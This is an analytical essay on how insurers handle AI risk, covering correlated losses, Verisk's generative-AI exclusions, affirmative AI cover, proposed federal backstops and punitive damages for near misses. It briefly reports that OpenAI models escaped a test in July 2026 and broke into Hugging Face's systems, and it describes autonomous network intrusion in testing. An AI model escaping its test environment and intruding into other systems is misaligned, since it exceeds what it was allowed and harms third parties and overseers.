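Almost everyone who publishes these warnings sells something that people are more likely to buy if they believe the warnings. Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Gallagher Re arranges reinsurance, which insurers need more of when they fear accumulation. Testudo, its partner on the March paper, sells specialised AI cover, which the paper lists among the available solutions. CyberCube, which has sorted AI catastrophes into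 six families of events, provides insurers with risk models. These interests are a reason to be careful with the dollar figures, though they don't make the mathematics wrong.

The warnings are also less independent than they may appear, because people from the same company contributed to more than one of them. In November 2026 the broker Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Three Aon employees had already contributed to the AIUC report, and one of them, Kevin Kalinich, warned there of "aggregated, systemic, correlated" losses.

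### Cyberattacks as the nearest real case

Insurers have few claims from AI models that failed everywhere at once, but they have years of experience with attacks on widely used software. AI could make those attacks accumulate faster. Anyone running the same flawed program is exposed, even if they don't use AI.

The number of claims from a software flaw depends heavily on the time between its discovery and its repair. For example, 10,000 policyholders might use the same program. Its maker publishes a fix, which 5% of them install within a day and 80% within 30 days. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, 2,000 companies are still vulnerable. If AI lets them do it in a day, 9,500 are. The insurer could then face nearly five times as many claims, even though the flaw is no worse and the companies install the fix just as quickly.

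Insurers paid attention to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article published in May, argues that insurability depends on time as well as probability, because insurers and their clients use the time between the discovery of a flaw and the damage it causes to prepare. It predicts higher premiums, stricter security requirements and some cyber risks that nobody will insure.

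The article contains no claims data. Insurers also responded more mildly at first. In August, insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

Defenders can use the same models. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to help release 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. So defenders can sometimes repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. But a fix protects a policyholder only once it is installed. Browsers usually update themselves, while a hospital scanner or a factory controller may run old software for years.

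Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos also created a problem for insurers, which Gallagher Re made the subject of its June report. Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, argued that nobody can meaningfully price the risk of a model that independent testers can't examine, so insurers would charge extra for their uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wants much wider access. The argument leaves out a benefit of restriction, which is that a model used by only a few organisations can't fail at thousands of policyholders and is harder for criminals to obtain.

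On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is encouraging for insurers, because they can make such practice a condition of cover. A client that installs fixes promptly and limits what each account can do is less likely to claim at the same time as many others.

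A week later, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, every time they completed the test. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. But the institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in. Good security practice stops most of today's attackers, who often use cheaper and weaker models, but it may stop fewer once models as capable as these become widely available.

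### What limits the spread

Trout and colleagues describe an alarming scenario, but they also give several reasons why a flaw might not affect everyone. Each provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Most software developers keep a backup from another provider ready to take over. Researchers, not criminals, have found most of the known weaknesses in AI agents. Attacks that could spread from one agent to another have so far worked only in demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

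Backup models are most useful in an outage, when software can switch to another model within seconds. The software won't switch if the first model keeps giving wrong answers that look right, and the second model may make the same mistakes for the reasons Zurich gives. A large outage could also send so many customers to the remaining providers that those providers slow down or fail too. Trout and colleagues suggest agreed rules for spreading this extra demand, and automatic controls to halt groups of misbehaving agents, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash.

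Fast fixes also limit how much harm a faulty AI model can do. Its developer may replace it after only a few months, and the change that made GPT-4o too agreeable lasted about a week. By contrast, insurers are still paying claims for asbestos that workers inhaled decades ago, because the material stayed in buildings and the illness took years to appear.

But a system that delivers fixes quickly can also spread mistakes quickly. The 2024 outage began with a routine update to a security product, and the update reached millions of devices before anyone could stop it. Insurers could create a similar shared weakness if they require every client to use the same few security products. Sending each update to a small share of customers first, and waiting before sending it to the rest, reduces the damage from a bad update. However, it leaves the other customers exposed for longer when the update fixes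 a flaw that attackers already know about.

Insurers can judge accumulation even when they have few past losses to study. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power, where insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very limited data, partly because they employed engineers to inspect the plants. An AI insurer could begin by asking each client which model it uses, whether it has a backup and how long it could work without either. Keeping this information up to date would be harder than it was for nuclear insurers, who had only dozens of reactors to inspect, because a client can change its AI model in an afternoon.

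## What do insurers refuse to cover, and who would pay for a catastrophe?

An insurer that can't find out which AI models its clients use can still exclude AI losses or cap what it pays for them. Exclusions and caps are better evidence of what insurers believe than their published warnings, because an insurer that misjudges a policy loses money. But insurers may exclude a loss because they think it is too large, because they can't estimate it, or because they expect another policy to cover it.

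The share of excluded combinations in Aon's grid of AI losses and policy types overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy that covers a given loss. Nobody expects a policy against employment claims to pay for a product recall, for example. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts 90 "excluded" combinations out of 112, about 80%, and treats them as a sign of retreat.

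### What the Verisk forms remove

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO writes the standard wording on which most American insurers base their general liability policies, the basic cover a business buys against claims from outsiders. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of each form:

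| Form | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the separate cover for products sold and work completed |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. If an AI system falsely accused a man of murder and he sued, either of the first two forms would probably free the general liability insurer from paying. An insurer that chose CG 40 48 would still pay if the system physically injured someone. None of the forms changes the coverage for the chatbot's false warranties, because general liability insurance already didn't cover them.

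The forms define generative AI broadly. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the definition in CG 40 47 includes any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Lyons illustrates insurers' worries with a badly calibrated vision system that approves thousands of defective products on a production line, but it is unclear whether the exclusion would apply to that case. A system that only sorts products into "pass" and "fail" doesn't create content in the ordinary sense, though an insurer could argue that each verdict is a response.

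The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed a much broader exclusion. It would remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. The wording isn't limited to generative AI, and an accusation is enough to trigger it. Three invented cases show the difference:

| Case | Verisk's CG 40 47 | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot falsely calls a customer a thief | Excluded | Excluded |
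| A cleaning robot knocks over a visitor | Probably covered, if its software only steers | Excluded, if the software counts as AI |
| A visitor slips on a wet floor and alleges that AI scheduling left too few cleaners | Depends on the software and its role in the fall | Excluded, even if the allegation is false |

CSIS fears that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a defendant of insurance just by mentioning AI in a complaint. That is possible, but most plaintiffs want the defendant to be insured, because otherwise there may be no money to collect. A careful lawyer would leave AI out of the wet-floor case. The wording would do more damage when AI is so central to the claim that the lawyer has to mention it.

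### When does a loss "arise out of" AI?

The Verisk forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons predicts new disputes over what the exclusions include. Suppose a manufacturer's engineer asks a model to design a bracket, then checks and approves the design. A supplier makes the bracket from weak steel, and it breaks and injures someone. The insurer could argue that the bracket would not exist without the model, so the injury arose out of AI. The manufacturer could reply that the design was sound and the steel caused the injury.

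American courts have often accepted arguments like the insurer's. The Texas Supreme Court, for example, said in 2004 that "arising out of" requires only that the harm would not have happened without the thing in question. But courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that they apply, which could be difficult if the manufacturer kept no record of which designs came from a model.

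John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that much AI risk is a development of existing risks, and that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Studer also sees risks that expose gaps in current insurance, but isn't certain that any risk is unique to AI.

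Marsh is a broker and would find policies with many exclusions harder to sell, but its argument against broad AI exclusions is still a good one, and it gets stronger as AI spreads. If employees use a model for most of their designs, letters and schedules, excluding all AI-related losses removes much of the cover the business thought it was buying. The argument is weaker against a narrow exclusion for losses that hit many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the failure of a model provider until they can insure such correlated losses. A manufacturer would then keep its cover for a bad bracket but not for a fault that affects thousands of companies at once.

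Cyber insurance has a similar problem with definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 heads of information security contributed to a review of the incident, according to CSIS. The review advised them to check how their cyber policies define "user", because a policy that limits users to employees and contractors may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

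### How far had insurers gone by December 2026?

More than 60 American insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and most of them chose Verisk's forms. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. These figures don't show how many policies contain the exclusions. AIG, for example, asked for permission but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion.

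Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in complex insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that people might not know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal. CSIS suggests that exclusions could become the norm in the next round of renewals. As of early December, there appears to be no public count of policies that contain them. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

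The 60 applications are weak evidence that insurers expect large losses, because applying for permission to exclude a risk is easy and an insurer may never use the exclusion. Adding it to policies would be stronger evidence, because clients can move to a competitor that leaves it out. If most insurers add exclusions and keep them despite losing clients, they must think the risk outweighs the lost business.

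Insurers seem to be reacting more to losses they can't yet estimate than to claims they have paid. Doyle described AI claims as "very limited" to date. CSIS points instead to lawsuits, citing data from the AI insurance firm Testudo that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But a cumulative count can only rise, and this one starts the year before ChatGPT came out.

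### What insurers are willing to sell

Some insurers have moved in the opposite direction and sell affirmative cover, which states explicitly that it pays for certain AI losses:

| Seller | What the policy is for | Highest known limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than agreed | – |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation | $25 million |
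| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | – |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | – |
| CFC | AI losses, written into seven existing types of policy | – |

Munich Re and its customer agree in advance on a measure of performance. For example, a lender might process 20,000 applications a year with a model that should get no more than 2% of them wrong. If the model gets 3% wrong, it makes 200 more mistakes than the limit allows. At an agreed $5,000 each, the policy would pay $1 million. Neither side has to prove that anyone was careless. The method only works if someone can count the mistakes, so it suits loan applications better than business strategy.

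Testudo covers only lawsuits brought during the policy period. AXA XL covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models. This excludes companies that just use a service such as ChatGPT, as many small businesses do. AXA XL can ask a developer how it trained and tested a model, but a café that uses a chatbot couldn't answer.

Insurers therefore accept AI losses that are small, well defined and open to inspection. They may keep limits low because they fear many claims at once as much as a loss at any one customer. If 1,000 customers each had a $25 million policy and one faulty model caused a full loss at all of them, the insurers would owe $25 billion.

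Trout and colleagues think companies could buy affirmative cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. They imagine "towers", in which one insurer pays the first part of a loss, another pays the next part, and so on. Twenty insurers that each took $50 million would provide $1 billion. Even $1 billion would be 20 times AIUC's current limit, and the industry would have about four years to reach it, whereas cyber insurance took roughly two decades to mature. Some reinsurers might also back several insurers in the same tower, so the risk would be less widely spread than it looked.

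### What AI developers can buy

Developers of leading models have the hardest time finding enough cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, arranged by Aon. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the real amount was lower. Either amount is small compared with the claims these companies face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for model providers, which means that insurers haven't committed enough capital to this risk.

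Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI incidents could cause. Zeballos-Roig (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the losses could be beyond insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. The company also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

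Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over one they left out. Anthropic's warning about existential risk is therefore weak evidence of how likely it thinks extinction is. Its warning about insurance is more informative, because Anthropic knows its own policies and, unlike an insurer or broker, gains no sales by calling its cover inadequate. It also has recent experience of a shortfall. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement.

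Developers pass some of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under those terms, a clinic that pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $3 million because of its mistakes could recover at most 2% of the loss. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to defend customers against claims. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone without limit.

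A developer can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, but much of the risk stays with the developer. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, the captive would be worth only what the developer had already put into it.

Someone with no contract may have even less protection than a customer. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke in. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

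### Who would pay for a larger loss?

Without a special scheme, the company at fault would pay until its insurance and assets ran out. Victims would bear the remaining losses unless the government chose to help them. For catastrophes caused by leading models, Trout and colleagues suggest some combination of a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop (a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear).

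A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. AI developers in a mutual would pay premiums based on their size and riskiness, and would cover one another's losses. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that members would monitor one another, since each would pay for the others' carelessness, and that no single company would control the board. But with three companies dominating the market, a mutual would have few members to share a loss. A catastrophe might also scare investors away from the whole industry, leaving the surviving members to pay when they found it hardest to raise money.

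Catastrophe bonds pass some of an insurer's risk to outside investors. An insurer might sell $200 million of bonds and hold the money in safe assets. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims. If not, the investors get it back with interest. This works well for hurricanes and earthquakes because instruments measure wind speed and ground movement. An AI bond could use the length of a cloud outage, but a measurable trigger for people losing control of an AI system is much harder to write.

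CSIS favours a layered federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, and adopts a sketch by Trout and colleagues for the amounts. The table compares this sketch with the existing nuclear scheme and with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which Congress passed in 2002 after insurers withdrew terrorism cover:

| Who pays | Nuclear accident | Terrorist attack | Proposed AI scheme |
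|---|---|---|---|
| First | The reactor's private insurance, $500 million | Each affected insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant types of insurance | Private cover, about $500 million |
| Next | All reactor operators together, about $16 billion | The government pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20% | A fund paid for by the AI industry, in the low tens of billions |
| Above that | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | Nobody automatically, once total losses pass $100 billion | The federal government |
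| Afterwards | – | Surcharges on business insurance may repay the government | Not specified |

The AI amounts are so close to the nuclear ones that they probably come from the nuclear scheme and not from any estimate of AI losses. CSIS says the exact figures matter less than using industry money before public money, but the figures still affect how much taxpayers would pay. If the industry fund held $20 billion, a $10 billion loss would cost taxpayers nothing. In the $100 billion disaster that Trout and colleagues describe, the first two layers would pay $20.5 billion and taxpayers would pay the remaining $79.5 billion. None of the layers would replace the trillions of dollars in lost output that Trout and colleagues also fear.

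The nuclear comparison also makes the AI scheme look better than it is. Operators of about 95 reactors share the second nuclear layer, paying up to roughly $158 million per reactor. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, each would owe $4 billion. The law caps nuclear operators' liability at the total of the first two layers and commits Congress only to consider what to do about losses above that, so the nuclear scheme lacks the open-ended government guarantee that people sometimes attribute to it.

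Under TRIA, the government starts paying much earlier. If an insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums suffers a $6 billion terrorism loss, it pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, and the government pays the other $4 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) point out that if total losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through later surcharges. The government then acts more like a lender, repaid by businesses that had nothing to do with the attack. Above the threshold, TRIA is more of a subsidy. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that TRIA has led insurers to take more risk, which is one reason CSIS prefers the nuclear model.

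Any AI scheme would need a rule for deciding which losses qualify. Nuclear reactors are at known sites, but a faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. Under TRIA, the Treasury Secretary must certify an attack as terrorism before the government pays. The Treasury certified no attacks in the programme's first two decades, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the certifying authority, to avoid years of litigation like the NotPetya dispute over the meaning of "war".

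Carpenter and colleagues would start by getting better estimates of the losses from an AI catastrophe, using an exercise the Treasury already runs for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would lose. The 2026 scenario combines a plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. An AI version would be cheap, as the terrorism programme costs $4–7 million a year to run. It would show whether a $20 billion fund is anywhere near large enough, though not how often the government would have to pay.

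In May 2026 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But even if it never pays out, a promise to cover the largest losses can make companies less careful, and an AI developer would benefit from the promise without necessarily paying for it.

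### Does insurance make developers safer?

Some advocates want insurance to prevent AI disasters as well as pay for them. Trout, who works for AIUC but did the research before joining, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims across all the houses, so it has a reason to demand precautions that individual owners would skip.

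AI developers may skip precautions for similar reasons. A company that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and one company's accident could damage the reputation of even the most careful developers. Developers also can't lose more than they own, so they don't bear the full cost of the worst disasters. An insurer could respond by charging lower premiums for safer systems, requiring regular tests, and refusing to cover companies that fail them. AIUC already requires customers to meet its own safety standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter.

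Trout gives several historical examples of insurers helping to reduce harm. American road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, with help from insurers who funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and insurers began sending inspectors. Better roads, medicine, machinery and laws also contributed, so these figures don't show how much the insurers achieved.

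In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious nuclear incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout says the insurers' estimate had the right order of magnitude. This suggests that insurers can judge a rare danger sensibly when they know they will have to pay for it.

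Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. They base this on the record of cyber insurers, which, according to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, competed by offering low prices and broad cover, asked clients only shallow questions about security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Cyber insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

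Insurers can also reduce their claims without reducing harm. Trout concedes that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, so that the findings could not become evidence of negligence. This makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed, but makes it harder for the client to prevent the next breach. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence, so that there would be less to gain from hiding the cause. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents.

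Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. But those improvements took about 20 years, and AI developers may build far more dangerous systems well before insurers learn how to inspect them. Trout also argues that crude pricing would help in the meantime. Premiums that rise with the scale of a company's AI use would give it a reason to expand more slowly. But they would give it no extra reason to make each system safer, because careful and careless companies using AI on the same scale would pay the same.

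The amount of cover also limits an insurer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. An insurer that has sold OpenAI $300 million of cover loses the same $300 million whether the damage is $300 million or $300 billion. It has good reason to ask about copyright and faulty products, but no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster. OpenAI's shareholders have far more to lose. Insurance could add a useful incentive only if the limits were much higher, as they might be in a developers' mutual, or if the law made smaller accidents much more expensive.

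### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who also contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, takes the second approach. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that is too large for any developer or insurer to pay for, or that leaves no court to award them. To deter such a disaster before one happens, he proposes that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's actual loss) against the developer when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly.

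Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer has only $100 billion, it could pay for just 1% of the disaster, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $99 million a year. Suppose also that the same fault has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing a near miss. The punitive damages that would restore the incentive are:

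$99 million ÷ (1/20) = $1.98 billion per near miss

A developer that expected to pay this would gain by spending up to $99 million a year to remove the fault, and no one would have to collect $10 trillion afterwards.

The calculation requires a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance were one in a million, the correct award would be a tenth as large. Weil's method also can't deter a danger that doesn't cause smaller accidents first. American courts would have to change their approach, since the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the near miss had caused $20 million in actual harm, the award in the example would be 99 times that.

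*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends a more conventional reform: strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims of ordinary accidents were paid, but only up to the limit insurers were willing to offer. Punitive damages could go beyond that limit. Some American states don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay any damages for its near misses itself.

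## How well have earlier warnings matched later events?

Insurers applied for permission to exclude AI losses before they had paid for many of them. In July 2026, Allianz reported that AI had climbed from tenth to second place in its Risk Barometer, the largest rise of any risk, but that clearly confirmed AI losses were still few.

Respondents can rank a risk highly without predicting losses from it. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Cyber remains top business risk but A.I. fastest riser in second place* (2026) reports that close to half of the Barometer's respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, while a fifth thought the opposite. A manager who is installing AI across a company may list it as a top concern because it takes up so much of her time. But Allianz itself expects AI losses to increase substantially, and later events can show whether it is right.

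### Hidden, delayed or exaggerated?

Allianz offers two explanations for the gap. One is that many AI losses have already happened but nobody can prove that AI was involved. The other is that losses tend to lag behind the adoption of a new technology. A sceptic would add a third, that the fear is exaggerated.

An insurer could distinguish between these explanations by grouping losses by the year in which the harm happened, counting the claims again each year, and re-examining a random sample of old claims for signs of AI. The invented figures below are for harm that happened in 2024:

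| Explanation | AI claims known by end of 2024 | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | AI losses found in old claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 10 | 12 | 13 | Many |
| Delayed | 10 | 40 | 90 | Few |
| Exaggerated | 10 | 12 | 13 | Few |

Allianz may eventually have the evidence to compare earlier warnings with later losses. Hinton reports that it is creating a framework to track AI claims by the cause of the loss, which it hopes to use for every type of insurance. One category, "AI-dependency loss", covers events that AI didn't cause but that did more damage because a company relied on it. In one case, an outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform, which used AI for forecasting and stock control. Warehouses had to switch to paper, and staff picked the wrong products. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than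 the outage did. But ordinary software on the same platform would have stopped too, so only the extra damage is due to AI. If Allianz counts the whole loss, its AI total will rise as companies adopt AI, even if the AI makes no mistakes.

The available figures mostly show that AI incidents and lawsuits are increasing. According to LiveNews.co.nz, MIT researchers recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. These are increases of 72% and 48%, during a period when the use of AI was also growing quickly. American investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. These suits are better evidence of coming claims than the incident counts, because insurers have to pay for lawyers even when the investors lose. However, many of the suits are about AI washing, which doesn't require any AI system to fail.

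Hinton cites an FBI estimate that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025, but many victims of fraud have no insurance against it. Insurance claims could therefore stay small even if losses from AI are large.

Surveys of insurance professionals can also make losses sound more common than they are. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, according to Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026). If each respondent had 200 clients, this result would require each client to have only about a one in 900 chance of a loss per year. The finding is compatible with Allianz's view that confirmed losses are few.

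### Pandemics before and after 2020

Two of the surveys that now rank AI also ranked infectious disease just before and just after COVID-19 spread around the world:

| Survey | Published | Place of infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| AXA | October 2019 | 8th |
| World Economic Forum | January 2020 | 10th by impact; outside the top ten by likelihood |
| AXA | October 2020 | 1st |
| World Economic Forum | January 2021 | 1st by impact; 4th by likelihood |

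The share of AXA's experts who named pandemics as a major emerging risk rose from 23% to 56% (Olano, 2020, *Pandemic overtakes climate change as top risk*). The World Economic Forum published its 2020 risk report on 15 January, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan. The report didn't mention COVID-19 (Knutson, 2020, *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*).

One disaster doesn't prove that a low rank was wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The high ranks afterwards were also partly reasonable, because the pandemic was still going on and lockdowns had proved expensive. The changes in how other risks ranked are better evidence of a bias towards recent news. AXA (2020) reports that the share of North American experts who considered climate change a major risk fell from 71% to 46% in a year. AI and big data dropped out of the top ten. Neither danger had become smaller, but respondents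 could choose only a few risks and now had a more urgent one to include.

The longer record shows a similar pattern. In the yearly lists reproduced in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), pandemics ranked fourth by impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008, when bird flu was a common worry. Infectious disease reached second place in 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, then fell to tenth by 2020. But an outbreak didn't always lead to a high ranking. Infectious disease was missing from the top five in January 2010, seven months after the World Health Organization declared swine flu a pandemic, but by then swine flu had turned out milder than many people feared.

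The World Economic Forum's written warnings were better than its rankings. In January 2019 it wrote that the world was "not prepared to respond to a significant pandemic threat" (World Economic Forum, 2019). Arab News' *Infectious diseases are set to become as great a risk* (2019) reported the Forum's estimate that pandemics would cost an average of 0.7% of the world's output a year, or $570 billion. This long-run average is consistent with a 7% loss once a decade and almost nothing in between.

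The Forum could fairly say that it had warned of a pandemic. But it had included infectious disease in every edition, and its 2020 list contained 30 risks, from asset bubbles to water crises. A list that long will probably include whatever disaster comes next. The Forum deserves more credit if it also persuaded readers to act on that risk rather than the other 29. AXA's chief executive, Thomas Buberl, said in 2020 that his company had considered health risks underestimated for years. Yet some of its own policies were unclear on the subject, and Asia Insurance Post reports that AXA lost a lawsuit over pandemic cover brought by five restaurant operators.

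### Cyberattacks before and after NotPetya

The World Economic Forum added cyberattacks to its list of risks in 2012, five years before NotPetya, the malware that caused the Merck dispute over the meaning of "war". Respondents ranked them fourth by likelihood that year. But cyberattacks were outside the top five in January 2017, five months before NotPetya spread. They were third a year later and seventh by January 2020. The Forum cautions that its definitions and its list of risks changed over the years, so small movements in rank mean little.

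Concern about cyber incidents grew more steadily in Allianz's survey. According to Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2025* (2025), cyber incidents ranked eighth ten years earlier, with 12% of responses. They first reached the top in 2020, and by 2025 they had 38% of responses.

Reacting to an event is sensible when people learn something new from it. Insurers learned relatively little from COVID-19 about how often pandemics happen, because there had been four others in the previous hundred or so years. They learned more from NotPetya about how cyber losses could spread. Crowell's *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023) explains that the malware entered through an update to accounting software. SecurityWeek reports that it infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and over 40,000 in the end. An insurer could not have learned from a risk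 ranking that an attack linked to a war in Ukraine would reach an American drug company this way.

It also could not have learned which policies would have to pay. Merck had no separate cyber insurance, but the property policies it claimed on expressly covered cyber losses, according to its law firm, Covington (2023). Merck sued more than 30 insurers in 2018, and a judge rejected their war-exclusion defence in December 2021. The appeals court agreed in May 2023, when eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million, according to *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (Sams, 2023). The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, a few days before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case (McGuireWoods, 2024), so that court never ruled on the question for other companies.

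The dispute lasted more than six years after the attack. This supports Allianz's argument that insurers can take years to learn what a new kind of risk costs them, and that the losses may appear under an unexpected type of policy. Cyber insurance offers less support for Allianz's stronger claim about AI, that companies often don't know AI contributed to a loss at all. Merck knew within minutes that something had gone badly wrong, and only the question of who would pay took years to settle.

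### Do respondents mean the same thing by "AI risk"?

It is less clear what event would confirm a warning about "AI risk" than a warning about a pandemic, which everyone could recognise when it came. *AI in focus* (Stanbrough, Fidlow and colleagues, October 2025) reports that when the broker WTW asked organisations for their top five emerging risks, 71 respondents included AI, but they used 36 different descriptions. One was the influence of AI on cyber risk.

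Stanbrough and colleagues conclude that organisations lack a shared understanding of the risk, which 71 respondents described in 36 different ways. That number may overstate the disagreement, since "AI" and "artificial intelligence" would count as two descriptions, and people who agree on the danger may word it differently. Even so, with this many descriptions, wording is unlikely to explain all the differences.

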